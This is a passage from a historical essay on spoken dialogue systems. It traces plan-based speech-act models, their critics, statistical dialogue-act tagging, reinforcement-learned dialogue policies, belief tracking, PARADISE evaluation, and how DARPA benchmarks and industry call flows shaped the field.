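This addressed the problem of speed well and explained differences in phrasing that the earlier theory had missed. But each convention needed its own rule, and conventions are irregular. "Got a light?" and "Got a dime?" are familiar requests, while "Got a donut?" sounds odd. The literal Czech translation of "Can you open the door?" doesn't readily work as a request. Hinkelman and Allen had checked their rule for "please" against 43 million words of news stories, which contained the word several hundred times. But their prototype had a limited set of rules and ran the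 examples in their papers and a few others.

Allen and Hinkelman also considered giving the rules weights, since "Can you open the door?" is much more often a request than a question. But "Can you eat three pizzas in ten minutes?" has the same form and is probably a real question. They weren't sure how to derive the weights, or whether weights would be unnecessary once context was taken into account.

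### People who believe everything that follows

An agent that satisfies Cohen and Perrault's axioms draws every conclusion that follows from its beliefs, a property philosophers call logical omniscience. A person with this property would know whether White can force a win at chess as soon as they learned the rules.

The idealisation that listeners are perfect reasoners affects what a program says. Suppose a passenger has heard that all trains to Windsor leave from gate 8, and later asks about the 3:15 to Windsor. A program built on this assumption would not mention the gate, because she could infer it. But the radio calls that Walker studied had shown that people do say things their listeners could infer.

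Logicians made the theories of belief more realistic. In 1984, Hector Levesque distinguished the beliefs an agent actually holds from those that merely follow from them. Kurt Konolige gave each agent a finite set of beliefs and a limited set of inference rules, so that it could not reach some conclusions. In 1990, Perrault turned the rule that hearers believe what they are told into a default that a hearer's existing beliefs can override. Even with these changes, a system's builder still had to decide which inferences a particular user would make.

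Mutual belief in theory involves an endless series of beliefs about each other's beliefs, but this caused less trouble in practice because Cohen's looping data structure and Traum's grounding rules both avoided it.

Strict deduction also had the opposite fault of missing plausible conclusions that it could not prove. In one of ATR's conversations, the office mentions to a caller that it expects linguists and psychologists at the conference. Under NP's rules, a person had to want to inform someone before informing them. The caller hadn't asked about this, so NP could not prove that the office wanted to tell him, and it failed to recognise the remark as information. It could not recognise advice for a similar reason. Myers concluded that such a program needs abduction, or inference to the best explanation, which McRoy and Hirst later used to repair misunderstandings.

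### One wrong word

Speech recognition made all of this harder. If a recogniser gets nine words in ten right and its errors are independent, it gets a whole eight-word sentence right only 43% of the time (0.9⁸). At the 30% error rate of TRAINS-95, this falls to about 6%.

A program that reasons by deduction treats its input as fact. If "no" is wrongly recorded as "now", the error passes into every conclusion that depends on it, and nothing marks those conclusions as doubtful. Allen's clerk program rated plans by how sensible they were for the passenger, not by how likely she was to have said the words in the input.

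NP could take in several versions of a sentence and reason about each separately. Its logic had five values, including "actual", "possible" and "inconsistent". But in practice, according to Myers, almost everything came out as "possible", so the program had no basis for choosing. He had calculated that about 59% of the known translation problems at ATR involved choosing between alternatives.

Attaching scores to the rules would not have been enough. Suppose one rule raises the score for "the next remark is advice" when the office wants to give advice, and another raises the score for "the office wants to give advice" when the remark is advice. Each score then raises the other, and both keep rising on very little evidence. Myers hoped to avoid this with Judea Pearl's methods for reasoning with probabilities.

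At Duke, Ronnie Smith designed the Circuit Fix-It Shop for spoken conversation and tested it more thoroughly than most. But he later wrote that the biggest deficiency of his original model was its general inability to deal with miscommunication. In follow-up work, he studied recorded dialogues for ways to prevent, detect and repair misunderstandings.

By the late 1990s, many systems scored the recogniser's output for confidence and asked for confirmation or switched to narrower questions when the score was low. This helped only if the user's next attempt was clearer. Glass reported that when JUPITER rejected an utterance, it was highly likely to reject the next one too, which he called a "rejection death spiral". Some callers tried to help by stressing every syllable, usually with poor results.

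### Do people follow plans?

The anthropologist Lucy Suchman challenged the idea behind these programs in *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987). She argued that plans are resources that people use to prepare for action and to explain it afterwards, but that they don't determine how the action goes. A canoeist, for example, may study rapids from above and plan a route between the rocks, but once in the water she responds to the current with whatever skill she has.

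Lucy Suchman filmed people at Xerox using a photocopier with a computerised help system. The system assumed a plan for each copying job and tracked the user's progress from the few actions it could detect, such as pressing a button. It could not hear users discussing what an instruction meant. If a user made a mistake but the detected actions still matched the plan, the system would go on to the next instruction.

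Planning researchers replied that their plans had never needed to specify every movement. In 1988, Michael Bratman, David Israel and Martha Pollack described plans as partial commitments that an agent fills in later. The main use of these commitments is to limit the options the agent has to consider. Grosz and Kraus's partial SharedPlans follow the same idea. Alonso Vera and Herbert Simon argued in 1993 that a program can respond to its surroundings at every step and still work with symbols.

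These answers deal with the canoeist fairly well, and Tambe's helicopter pilots, which regrouped when a scout crashed, are a working example. The photocopier is harder because a program can revise its plan only if it detects that something has changed, and it usually has much less information than a person in the room. Myers, who was building a plan recogniser, conceded part of Suchman's point. He wrote that people rarely search for plans in daily life because most situations resemble earlier ones, and that logical methods predicted what "should" happen and ignored what did happen.

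Terry Winograd, who had built SHRDLU, had also turned against this approach. In *Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986), he and Fernando Flores describe someone who asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator. She is told yes, but she can't see any, so she asks where it is and learns that it is in the cells of an eggplant. What counts as water depends on why she wants to know, and Winograd and Flores argued that nobody can write down in advance all the background needed to settle such questions. In their view, a program can work only with the objects and properties its programmer chose to describe.

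A planner can answer this critique by inferring that she is thirsty. Allen's clerk made the same kind of inference when he told a passenger the departure gate, which she hadn't asked for. But a planner can infer thirst only if someone has listed it among the possible goals, along with checking for damp or finding water for a car radiator. The critique therefore has little force against a program with two goals, but much more against one that is supposed to talk about anything.

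### Would better machines have solved it?

Better speech recognition would have prevented many failures, including more than half of those at Duke. But when TRAINS-96 rejected a request to change a route, Stent and Allen mostly blamed the planner and the dialogue manager. NP's prediction of a refund would have been wrong even with a perfect transcript.

Faster computers would similarly have helped with some problems much more than others. In 1990, according to Myers, high-quality speech-to-speech interpretation took many minutes, and improvements of a few orders of magnitude in computers and algorithms would have cut that to many tenths of a second. Searching a few hundred chains of inference would also have become trivial. But where the number of possibilities doubles with each new observation, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more observations in the same time.

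Wilks and Catizone's 1999 survey, *Human-Computer Conversation*, supports the view that speech wasn't the only obstacle. They wrote that nearly thirty years of theory had "not led to much robust conversational performance". The well-known systems of the 1970s, including SHRDLU and the Toronto railway clerk, had vocabularies of a few dozen words at most, and a single word in an unexpected place could leave them understanding nothing. Their users typed, so misheard speech can't explain these failures.

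Wilks and Catizone thought the best performer was still PARRY, which the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby had released in about 1973. It imitated a paranoid patient by matching the user's words against some 6,000 hand-written patterns. It could keep up a conversation for dozens of turns, and psychiatrists could not tell its remarks from those of real patients. This suggests that hand-written rules could handle a wide range of conversation if the system did very little reasoning. PARRY's misunderstandings also looked like symptoms of paranoia, an advantage that a system for answering railway enquiries would not have had.

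Wilks and Catizone judge the later task-based systems too harshly. Dialogos recognised more than 3,000 words and found most of its callers the trains they asked for, which PARRY could not have done. They also had a stake in the comparison, because their own program, CONVERSE, was built, like PARRY, to have something to say, and had won a prize for humanlike conversation in 1997. They hoped to make further progress with large collections of recorded dialogue, from which a program might learn how conversations go. Such collections had only recently become available, and very few were labelled with the speech act each utterance performed.

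## How did statistical methods do the same jobs?

In 1997, eight linguistics students at the University of Colorado spent three months labelling every utterance in transcripts of 1,155 telephone calls as a question, an answer, an apology or something else. Wilks and Catizone had hoped for collections like this, because a program can find what usually follows a question by counting examples, without anyone writing a rule.

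Statistical methods took over three jobs that builders had done with rules. Taggers, which label each utterance with a dialogue act, replaced the rules for inferring what a speaker was doing. Learned policies replaced hand-written strategies for deciding what to say next. To cope with misheard words, programs began to keep probabilities for several possible goals, whereas earlier programs had settled on one interpretation and tried to repair it later.

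### Guessing the act from the words and the act before

The calls came from Switchboard, a collection of conversations between pairs of strangers about a topic of general interest. In *Dialogue Act Modeling for Automatic Tagging and Recognition of Conversational Speech* (2000), Stolcke, Ries and colleagues merged the students' detailed codes into 42 dialogue acts. Statements made up 36% of the utterances, and 19% were "backchannels", sounds such as "uh-huh" that encourage the other person to go on. Only 2% were yes/no questions.

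For utterances with the words *W*₁, *W*₂ and so on, the tagger looks for the acts *U*₁, *U*₂ and so on that maximise

P(*U*₁) × P(*W*₁ | *U*₁) × P(*U*₂ | *U*₁) × P(*W*₂ | *U*₂) × …

P(*U*₂ | *U*₁) is the probability that the second act follows the first, and P(*W*₂ | *U*₂) is the probability that someone performing the second act uses the words *W*₂. The tagger estimates both from the labelled calls. The error corrector in TRAINS-95 worked on the same principle.

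In one Switchboard call, a speaker asks, "So do you go to college right now?" and the other says, "Yeah." Suppose the first utterance can only be a yes/no question or a statement, and the second can only be an answer or a backchannel. In the table, the first number in each row is P(*U*₁) × P(*W*₁ | *U*₁), in millionths:

| First act | Second act | First utterance | Second act, given the first | "Yeah", given the second act | Product |
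|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes/no question | yes-answer | 20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 3.00 |
| yes/no question | backchannel | 20 | 0.02 | 0.34 | 0.14 |
| statement | yes-answer | 1.8 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| statement | backchannel | 1.8 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.16 |

The values 0.30, 0.26 and 0.34 are real Switchboard frequencies, and the others are partly or wholly invented for illustration. A question followed by an answer is by far the most probable reading. If the first speaker had clearly made a statement, the same "yeah" would probably have been a backchannel, because 0.26 × 0.34 is much larger than 0.01 × 0.50.

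Stolcke and colleagues trained the tagger on 1,115 conversations and tested it on 19 others:

| What the tagger used | Correct on transcripts | Correct on recognised speech |
|---|---|---|
| words only | 54.3% | 42.8% |
| words and how common each act is | 68.2% | 61.8% |
| words and the previous act | 70.6% | 64.3% |
| words and the previous two acts | 71.0% | 64.8% |

Labelling every utterance a statement would have been right 35% of the time, and human labellers agreed with each other on 84% of utterances. Most of the improvement over words alone came from knowing how common each act is. Knowing the previous act added only about two and a half percentage points, so context helped less than the college example suggests.

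The recogniser got 41% of the words wrong, but this lowered the tagger's accuracy by only about six points. The tagger used up to 2,500 possible versions of each utterance, weighted by how likely they were. Intonation helped distinguish some acts that can share the same words. For example, a "yeah" that expresses agreement tends to be longer and louder than one that merely encourages the speaker. Over all 42 acts, though, intonation raised accuracy on recognised speech only from 64.3% to 65.0%.

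These results depended on information that a live system wouldn't have had. People had already divided the speech into utterances, and the tagger could use later parts of the call.

Stolcke and colleagues also hoped that knowing the dialogue act would help the recogniser identify the words, as predictions had helped Dialogos. But the word error rate fell only from 41.2% to 40.9%, which could have been chance, and even with human-labelled acts it fell only to 40.3%. Knowing the act cut errors in "no" answers from 29.4% to 11.8%, but it hardly helped with statements, and most of the words were in statements and opinions.

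### What a recognised plan contains that a label doesn't

In an example from the textbook chapter *Dialogue and Conversational Agents*, a travel agent asks a client what day in May he wants to travel, and he replies that he needs to be there for a meeting from the 12th to the 15th. A tagger would presumably label this reply a statement, which is correct but doesn't help book a flight. A plan-based program can infer that he has to be in the city before the meeting starts, that flying would get him there, and that he therefore wants to arrive before the 12th.

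The tagger thus did only the first part of the job that Allen's railway clerk program had done, but it had an advantage with conventional phrasing. The 42 acts include one for directives, with the example "Why don't you go first", a request worded as a question. Allen and Hinkelman had not been sure how to derive weights for such conventions, and labelled calls made it possible to derive them by counting. Switchboard was poorly suited to learning this convention, however, because only 0.4% of its utterances were directives.

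### One question or two?

Labelling suits statistical methods because people largely agree on the right label. It's harder to say what a program's next utterance should be, since several may be reasonable and a bad choice may only cause trouble some turns later. Levin, Pieraccini and Eckert therefore treated dialogue as a Markov decision process, which has four parts:

- The **state** is what the program records about the conversation so far, such as which slots it has filled.
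- The **actions** are what it can do next, such as asking for the month.
- The **reward** is a number that says how good the result is. A cost is a negative reward.
- The **policy** gives an action for each state.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the conversation got there.

Levin and her colleagues illustrated this with a program that only has to obtain a date. It has 411 states: 366 with a full date, 31 with only a day, 12 with only a month, a start state and an end state. The program can ask for the day, the month, or both at once, or it can submit the form and say goodbye. It receives a penalty of *W*i for each action, *W*e for each wrong value and *W*f for each empty slot. The probability of misrecognizing a value is *p*o after the open question "Which date?" and *p*d after a narrower one like "Which month?"

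Barzilay (2004) compares three policies in *Dialogue Systems*. The last two columns of the table use made-up values, with *W*i = 1, *W*e = 10 and *W*f = 5. For the poor recogniser, *p*o is 0.20 and *p*d is 0.10. For the better one, they are 0.08 and 0.05.

| Policy | Expected cost | Poor recogniser | Better recogniser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say goodbye at once | *W*i + 2*W*f | 11 | 11 |
| Ask one question, then say goodbye | 2*W*i + 2*p*o*W*e | 6 | 3.6 |
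| Ask two questions, then say goodbye | 3*W*i + 2*p*d*W*e | 5 | 4 |

Two questions are better than one if

*p*o − *p*d > *W*i / 2*W*e

which is 0.05 here. With the poor recogniser, the narrower questions prevent enough errors to repay the extra turn. With the better recogniser they don't.

The weights matter as much as the error rates. If the penalty for an empty slot were only 1, saying goodbye at once would have a total penalty of 3 and would be mathematically the best policy with either recogniser, even though the service would be useless.

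With more states and actions, nobody can compare all the policies by hand. The program instead calculates a value Q for taking action *a* in state *s*:

Q(*s*, *a*) = R(*s*, *a*) + Σ P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) × max Q(*s*′, *a*′)

The sum runs over every state *s*′ that might come next, and "max" picks the best action *a*′ available there. An action is worth its immediate reward plus the average value of where it leads, assuming the program chooses the best action from then on. The program starts with rough values and recalculates them until they settle.

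To learn a dialogue strategy, a program needs to know how often each action leads to each state, which takes many conversations. Levin and her colleagues built a simulated user from statistics of recorded flight enquiries, and their program held tens of thousands of conversations with it. According to Barzilay, the program learned to greet the user, ask questions to narrow the search, then consult the database. If it found no flights, it asked the user to relax a condition. A competent designer might have written the same strategy, so the result mainly shows that the method can find a sensible one. It doesn't show how real callers would have reacted.

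### Learning from 311 telephone calls

Singh, Litman and colleagues, in *Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning* (2002), used real people. Their system, NJFun, told callers about things to do in New Jersey. It needed an activity, a place and a time of day, and it had two kinds of choice to make:

- It could ask an open question ("How may I help you?") or a narrower one ("Please say the name of the town or city that you are interested in").
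- Once it had a value, it could ask the caller to confirm it or move on.

Designers disagreed about both choices, which was one reason to learn them from data. Singh and colleagues had few calls to learn from, so they reduced each state to seven features, such as the recogniser's confidence and whether there had been trouble earlier in the call. This left 62 states, 42 of which offered a choice between two actions. That made 2⁴² possible policies, or more than four trillion.

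In the training phase, 54 AT&T employees made 311 calls for assigned tasks such as finding a winery near Lambertville that was open in the morning. NJFun chose at random whenever it had a choice. It received a reward of +1 if its final database query matched the task exactly, and −1 otherwise. At Duke, 141 dialogues had been enough to compare only two settings. NJFun could consider many more policies because each call provided evidence about every choice made in it, and that evidence could be combined across calls that differed in their other choices.

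The learned policy starts with the open question and generally asks narrower ones if that fails. It mostly confirms values when the recogniser's confidence is low, but how low depends on the slot and on how the call has gone. A designer would probably have guessed the general pattern but not the individual thresholds. Another 21 employees then tested the policy in 124 calls:

| Measure | Random choices | Learned policy |
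|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 52% | 64% |
| Tasks completed, caller's first two | 66% | 55% |
| Tasks completed, caller's last four | 46% | 69% |
| "I'd use NJFun regularly" (1 to 5) | 2.87 | 2.72 |

The overall gain narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.059), but a measure that gave credit for partly correct queries improved significantly. The gain came entirely from the later tasks. Singh and colleagues suggest that the policy suited experienced callers because most of the training calls came from people who had already used the system at least twice. The drop on the first two tasks could be due to chance, but it could be a problem for a service whose callers ring only once.

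Random choice is also a weak baseline. Singh and colleagues compared the learned policy with hand-designed ones by finding training calls in which the random choices happened to match a given policy throughout. Calls that matched the learned policy succeeded 10 times out of 12, compared with 7 out of 11 for a simple policy of always asking openly and always confirming. Four other standard policies did worse. But the learned policy was chosen because it did well in those same calls. With new callers, it succeeded 64% of the time, the same rate as the simple policy in the training calls. NJFun therefore provides fairly good evidence that learning beats choosing at random between sensible options, but much weaker evidence that it beats a good designer.

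### Turning satisfaction into a score

NJFun's callers completed more tasks but didn't rate the system any higher. This raises the question of what a dialogue program should maximise. In her Design-World simulations, Marilyn Walker had chosen the weight of each kind of effort herself. In *PARADISE* (1997), Walker, Litman and colleagues proposed estimating these weights from users' ratings.

Their example uses two Italian train enquiry systems. One confirms each item with a separate question and takes 23 utterances to find a train. The other includes what it has understood in its next question and takes 10. An earlier comparison had found that the first kind of system succeeded more often but took about twice as long, and it gave no way to tell whether success or speed mattered more.

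PARADISE first measures success by how often the values that system and user exchanged match those in the assigned task. It corrects for lucky matches with

κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E))

where P(A) is the actual rate of agreement and P(E) is the rate to expect by chance. With invented data for the two systems, P(E) is 0.079. The slower system gets 79.5% of values right, so κ is 0.777, and the faster one gets 59% right, so κ is 0.555. The correction makes it possible to compare a task with four possible answers to one with thousands.

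The overall score is then

performance = α × κ − (*w*₁ × *c*₁ + *w*₂ × *c*₂ + …)

where *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on are costs, such as the number of utterances or repairs, and PARADISE puts all the measures on a common scale. Users rate their conversations, and linear regression finds the weights α, *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on that best predict the ratings. If users care much more about getting the right train than about saving a minute, α will be large and the slower system will win. The resulting score could also serve as a reward for a program that learns.

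According to the *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019), researchers applied PARADISE to systems for e-mail, voice dialling and train timetables. They found that it could predict ratings and identify what influenced them. But it could not distinguish between groups of users, so a single formula might have hidden the difference between NJFun's new and experienced callers. *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021) describes PARADISE as a common reference point for newer methods, but says it is used much less in practice because more sophisticated chatbots are arguably too complex for it.

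### Keeping several goals in play

A Markov decision process assumes that the program knows what state it is in. With a poor recogniser it often doesn't, because the slot it has just filled may contain the wrong town. Jason Williams and Steve Young's 2007 article on spoken dialogue dealt with this by using a *partially observable* Markov decision process. The program keeps a probability, called a belief, for each thing the user might want. After taking action *a* and hearing a reply, it updates its belief *b* in each possible goal *s*:

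*b*′(*s*) = *k* × Σ P(*u*) × P(*u* | *s*, *a*) × *b*(*s*)

The sum runs over everything the user might have said. P(*u*) is the recogniser's confidence that the user said *u*, and P(*u* | *s*, *a*) is the probability that someone with goal *s* would say it. The constant *k* makes the beliefs add up to 1.

Suppose a caller to a bus information line wants to leave from Highland Avenue. The recogniser gets the name wrong, the program asks again, and the recogniser returns a different wrong name. This happened in a real call, but the example here uses invented numbers and shortens the list of stops to three. It assumes that all three are equally likely at first and that callers always name the stop they want.

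| Stop | Confidence, first answer | Belief | Confidence, second answer | Belief × confidence | New belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge Avenue | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| Highland Avenue | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.62 |
| Heron Avenue | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.19 |

A program that used only the recogniser's best guess would have chosen Ridge Avenue and then Heron Avenue. The program that tracks beliefs now favours Highland Avenue, which was never the best guess. The deductive programs had discarded the evidence from lower-ranked guesses.

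The calculation treats the two answers as independent evidence, which can reinforce an error. If the recogniser mishears the name the same way twice, with the same confidences, the belief in Ridge Avenue rises from 0.5 to 0.6.

### What happened with real bus passengers

Belief tracking had done well in laboratory studies. Williams (2011), in *An Empirical Evaluation of a Statistical Dialog System in Public Use*, reports the first test with the public. AT&T Let's Go gave bus times for Pittsburgh and received 742 calls between mid-July and mid-August 2010. Unlike the recruits in most earlier trials, these callers actually wanted a bus. Williams checked whether the goal with the highest belief was right more often than the recogniser's best guess:

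| Slot | Answers | Recogniser's best guess correct | Highest belief correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route | 1,520 | 50.6% | 52.6% |
| Location | 2,235 | 59.3% | 55.7% |
| Date | 173 | 71.7% | 80.3% |
| Time | 157 | 51.0% | 40.1% |

Belief tracking helped with two slots and hurt with two others. Overall, it got 52 fewer answers right because location, one of the slots it hurt, was by far the most common.

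Williams traced much of the damage to bad estimates. The initial probability of a location depended on how many bus stops its name covered. "Downtown" covered 17 stops and "airport" only one, so the program gave the airport a low probability, even though many callers wanted to go there. Records of earlier calls would have shown this, but Williams had deliberately not used them, to find out whether the program could manage without them. The code that estimated confidence for routes, locations and times also had a bug that gave too much weight to the recogniser's second guess, and this did the most harm to times.

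Results for dates were good mainly because the recogniser's lists were short and often contained the right answer even when it wasn't first. Another bug made the program treat every date as uncertain and ask again more often, which gave belief tracking more evidence to combine and so more opportunities to help.

Despite this, AT&T Let's Go completed more tasks than any other system in that year's public comparison. The test therefore shows that belief tracking needs good data from the people who will use it, not that the method is a bad idea. *A Critical Analysis Of Two Statistical Spoken Dialog Systems In Public Use*, a later study by Williams, again found a mixture of gains and losses. Williams blamed inaccurate estimates, poor confidence scores and correlated recognition errors like those in the Ridge Avenue case. He also found signs of a more basic weakness in modelling a conversation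 as a process that generates the recogniser's output.

### What people still wrote by hand

All of these programs learned within limits people had set. Linguists defined the 42 dialogue acts. NJFun's builders chose its three slots, the seven features of a state, the two actions available in each of the 42 states, the wording of every prompt and the reward. They also fixed the action in the remaining states so that the program could not, for example, open a call by saying goodbye. They thought a skilled person who knew the application should design the states.

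AT&T Let's Go was even more restricted. It asked for one slot at a time, and a hand-written policy used the beliefs to decide whether to accept a value or ask again.

NJFun and AT&T Let's Go were still frame-based systems like GUS, with better ways of deciding what to put in a slot or when to confirm it. Learning helped most with small decisions that were too numerous for a designer to test one by one. It did not let a system handle goals its builders had left out, so NJFun could not have helped a caller who wanted a hotel, just as JUPITER could not help the caller who asked about the tides.

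Neural networks later removed much of this hand-written structure. In an "end-to-end" system, a network learns to produce the next reply from the conversation so far, so nobody has to define slots or dialogue acts. Jurafsky and Martin describe how chatbots trained on recorded conversations either copied a reply from an earlier conversation or generated a new one, using one network to encode the conversation and another to produce the words. In one sample dialogue, BlenderBot, a neural chatbot from Facebook, agrees to sing a song about baking, then asks for a few days, saying it is a teacher without much free time. Its replies are fluent, but it can't sing, which a hand-written list of its actions would have shown. Large language models extended this approach by learning to predict the next word in far larger and more varied collections of text. Developers then trained some of them further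 with a reward estimated from people's judgements of their replies, much as PARADISE had estimated its weights from users' ratings.

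## Why did the field change course when it did?

Statistical methods took over dialogue systems in stages, and any explanation of the change has to fit the order in which this happened. They spread through speech recognition in the early 1980s and reached the interpretation of single questions around 1990. Researchers began applying them to the choice of what to say next only in the late 1990s. By then, companies had already passed over elaborate planners in favour of hand-built frames and call flows (diagrams with a prompt at each node and an arrow for each possible answer).

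### Speech first, dialogue last

*Spoken Language Communication with Machines* (Pieraccini and Lubensky, 2005) describes a five-year, $15 million project that DARPA, the US defence research agency, began in 1971. The project aimed to understand speech with a 1,000-word vocabulary, fewer than 10% errors and almost no delay. Three of the four systems in the final test reasoned with rules about sounds, words and grammar. The fourth, Harpy, searched a network of 15,000 nodes that represented every sentence it could accept. Harpy came closest to the target and understood 95% of the test sentences, but it took four minutes to process a three-second sentence.

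In the mid-1970s, Fred Jelinek's group at IBM began to estimate the probabilities of sounds and word sequences from recordings. Almost every speech laboratory adopted this approach after Bell Laboratories published experiments and a tutorial in the early 1980s.

Methods of interpreting language changed when researchers started working with questions that people made up as they spoke. One traveller began, "From um sss from the Philadelphia airport um". Grammars written for tidy sentences could not handle such speech. AT&T developed a statistical method that picked out only the meaningful phrases, and other laboratories adopted versions of it.

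Dialogue management was the last component to adopt statistical methods. In 1999, Glass mentioned learned dialogue strategies only as something some researchers were exploring. By then, two young companies, Nuance and SpeechWorks, had spent several years selling systems that led callers through fixed questions. Their customers included FedEx and United Airlines.

### A test made of single questions

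Most of the work on spontaneous questions took place in DARPA's air travel project, ATIS, which ran shared tests from 1990 to 1994. Its organisers could follow the model of an earlier DARPA project, in which every laboratory tested its speech recogniser on the same sentences each year and error rates fell from 10% to a few per cent within a few years.

Recognisers are easy to compare because everyone agrees which words the speaker said. Laboratories had no such agreement about how to write down what a sentence means. ATIS avoided the problem by comparing only the answers that systems retrieved from a flight database. Price, in *Evaluation of Spoken Language Systems*, explained the procedure in 1990:

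1. Volunteers received a travel problem, such as planning a business trip to four cities for a client who liked flying on different kinds of aircraft. They spoke their questions to what they thought was a computer. In fact, one hidden person typed the questions and another looked up the answers.
2. The organisers gave the laboratories some of the questions to develop their systems with and kept others for the test.
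3. For each test question, they prepared a reference answer from the database.
4. Every laboratory ran its system on the same unseen questions, and a program compared the results with the reference answers.

The published scores also helped laboratories combine their strengths. In 1992, SRI International scored well at interpreting questions and BBN at recognising speech. When they paired SRI's interpreter with BBN's recogniser, SRI's error score on spoken questions fell from 45.4% to 39.9%.

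The first test, in June 1990, used only "class A" questions, which had one clear answer and made sense by themselves. *Beyond Class A*, by Hirschman, Dahl and colleagues, reports that 63% of 774 sentences in the development data were class A, while 19% depended on something earlier in the conversation. For example, one traveller asked for flights from Atlanta to Denver, then for flights "going on to San Francisco", then for the fare on United 343, and then "What about Continental 1295?" To answer the last question, a system has to know that the traveller wants the fare from Denver to San Francisco. Grosz and Sidner's stack was designed to track such connections, but only the first of these four questions would have qualified for the test.

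Price acknowledged that the evaluation ignored dialogue beyond one question and its answer. Hirschman and colleagues proposed including follow-up questions and giving each system the correct earlier questions and answers, so that one mistake would not affect later answers. By 1992 the tests did include follow-ups. But Polifroni, Hirschman and colleagues pointed out in *Experiments in Evaluating Interactive Spoken Language Systems* that a system working through someone else's recorded conversation only observes it. If Allen's railway clerk program had taken such a test and asked "The train to Windsor?", nobody would have been there to say yes, and the program would presumably have scored nothing for the question.

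### What the score rewarded

SRI's entry shows how the test could influence a system's behaviour. The score was

weighted error = (2 × wrong answers + unanswered questions) / all questions

so a wrong answer cost twice as much as no answer. Appelt and Jackson, in *SRI International Results February 1992 ATIS Benchmark Test*, report that after their system failed on one question, they had it refuse all further questions until the traveller clearly started a new topic. They called this a "ridiculous" way to treat a real user, but believed it would give the best score. Afterwards they ran the transcribed questions again with other settings:

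| Setting | Right | Wrong | Unanswered | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After a failure, refuse follow-ups (official entry) | 533 | 60 | 94 | 31.1% |
| Always try to answer follow-ups | 554 | 72 | 61 | 29.8% |
| Answer only when certain | 480 | 38 | 169 | 35.7% |

The team had guessed wrong, since trying to answer follow-up questions would have scored slightly better. The scoring formula therefore didn't force anyone to neglect conversation, but it led a capable team to enter a system they would not have given to a real traveller.

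The test did not require statistical interpretation either. SRI's interpreter used hand-written patterns to fill 110 slots in 20 types of template. Its rules for follow-ups drew on a plan-based model like Grosz and Sidner's, and kept a traveller's earlier requirements as long as they fitted a single trip. The program was much simpler than the older theory, but a few of its rules still drew on it.

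Individual scores could also mislead. One question asked for a flight "by six seat airplane". The system at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology took "by six" to mean before 6 am and found no flights. It received full credit because the reference answer also listed no flights. In another case, it found 279 flights instead of 278 and got no credit.

Polifroni and colleagues therefore gave fifteen people four travel problems to solve with two versions of the system. One version answered only if it could parse the whole sentence, and the other also answered when it could parse just part of it. People found the right solution 90% of the time with the version that accepted partial parses, compared with 70% for the stricter one, even though it answered 18% of their questions wrongly and the stricter one only 1%. People could usually notice a wrong answer and try again, but a refusal gave them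 little help. The experiment did not test planning, but it measured whether people solved their problems, which scoring against the answer key could not do.

### Scoring whole conversations

DARPA's next travel project, Communicator, began in the late 1990s and focused on dialogue. Its participants all worked on the same task, planning complicated trips. In their joint test in 2000, 72 people called nine systems and held 662 dialogues.

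SRI had tried seven settings on the same 687 recorded questions. Laboratories could not reuse Communicator's recordings this way, because callers had been responding to whatever a particular system asked them. A laboratory had to recruit more callers to find out whether the system would have done better by asking a different question.

Scoring whole dialogues did not immediately favour learned strategies. *Where Do We Go from Here?* (Pieraccini and Huerta, 2008) describes systems from the Communicator period that still used hand-written descriptions of goals. One kept an agenda of facts to collect and extended it when the caller added another flight. Another arranged goals and subgoals in a tree, with preconditions on its actions. These systems were modest planners, built for a single subject.

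### Counting papers and people

Recollections of the change tend to favour the winners, but some researchers have measured it. In *Studying the History of Ideas Using Topic Models*, Hall, Jurafsky and Manning analysed about 12,500 papers on computational linguistics, focusing on 1978 to 2006. Their program grouped words that tend to occur in the same papers, such as "plan", "speaker", "goal" and "act", and calculated how much of each year's papers belonged to each group.

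Plan-based dialogue was one of the three topics that declined most steeply. Probabilistic models began to rise around 1988. Six of the ten papers from that year that best fitted the new methods were about speech or came from people who had already published on it, including groups at IBM and AT&T. Only one of the ten appeared at the main conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), so the new ideas came largely from outside the core of the field. Within dialogue research, the vocabulary of planning gave way to more applied terms: "user", "system", "task" and "speech".

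These figures are shares, which can fall even if nobody stops working on a topic. If ten papers in a hundred are about planning and another hundred papers on speech arrive, planning drops from 10% to 5%. DARPA's workshops of 1989 to 1994, which are included in the archive, had a similar effect because they produced a huge temporary spike in speech papers. People were still publishing on planning later in the decade, and the papers most typical of the topic include one by McRoy and Hirst from 1995 and one by Carberry and Lambert from 1999. The decline therefore shows that planning became less prominent, but not that its supporters changed their minds.

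*Towards a Computational History of the ACL* (Anderson, McFarland and Jurafsky, 2012) tracks which pairs of topics researchers worked on in the same year. The pattern changed sharply in 1989 and again after 1994. Those dates match ATIS, DARPA's workshops and a parallel contest in extracting facts from written reports. In the 1980s, planning and speech acts had belonged to a large group of traditional linguistic topics. During the contests, researchers moved into government-sponsored topics, and some then went on to probabilistic methods.

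Many of these authors were new to the field. Of the 50 most productive people who first published in the archive in 1989, 25 were speech researchers. Sixteen of those 25 stopped publishing there once the contests ended, and the other nine stayed, mostly by moving towards written language. Established authors were also more likely to keep publishing during the contests than before them. That likelihood fell after the contests but stayed above its earlier level.

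Anderson and colleagues conclude that the contests were a major bridge to modern probabilistic research. The dates and researchers' movements support this, but there is no comparable field without contests to show whether the change would have happened anyway. Anderson and colleagues also accept that people may have stayed in the field for the new methods and topics as well as the money.

### Why companies kept writing rules

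Research moved towards learned methods while telephone services kept using rules. Pieraccini and Huerta explain this by a principle they call VUI-completeness (VUI is short for voice user interface). Designers had to specify what a system would do in every possible situation. A call could end only with the task completed as designed or with a planned fallback, such as a transfer to an operator. The designers drew the call flow, worded every prompt and listed the answers the system would accept at each point. The client paying for the system could then check and approve the design.

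The lists of accepted answers also helped the recogniser, much as predictions had in Dialogos. After the question "From which city is the flight departing?", the recogniser could search mainly for city names.

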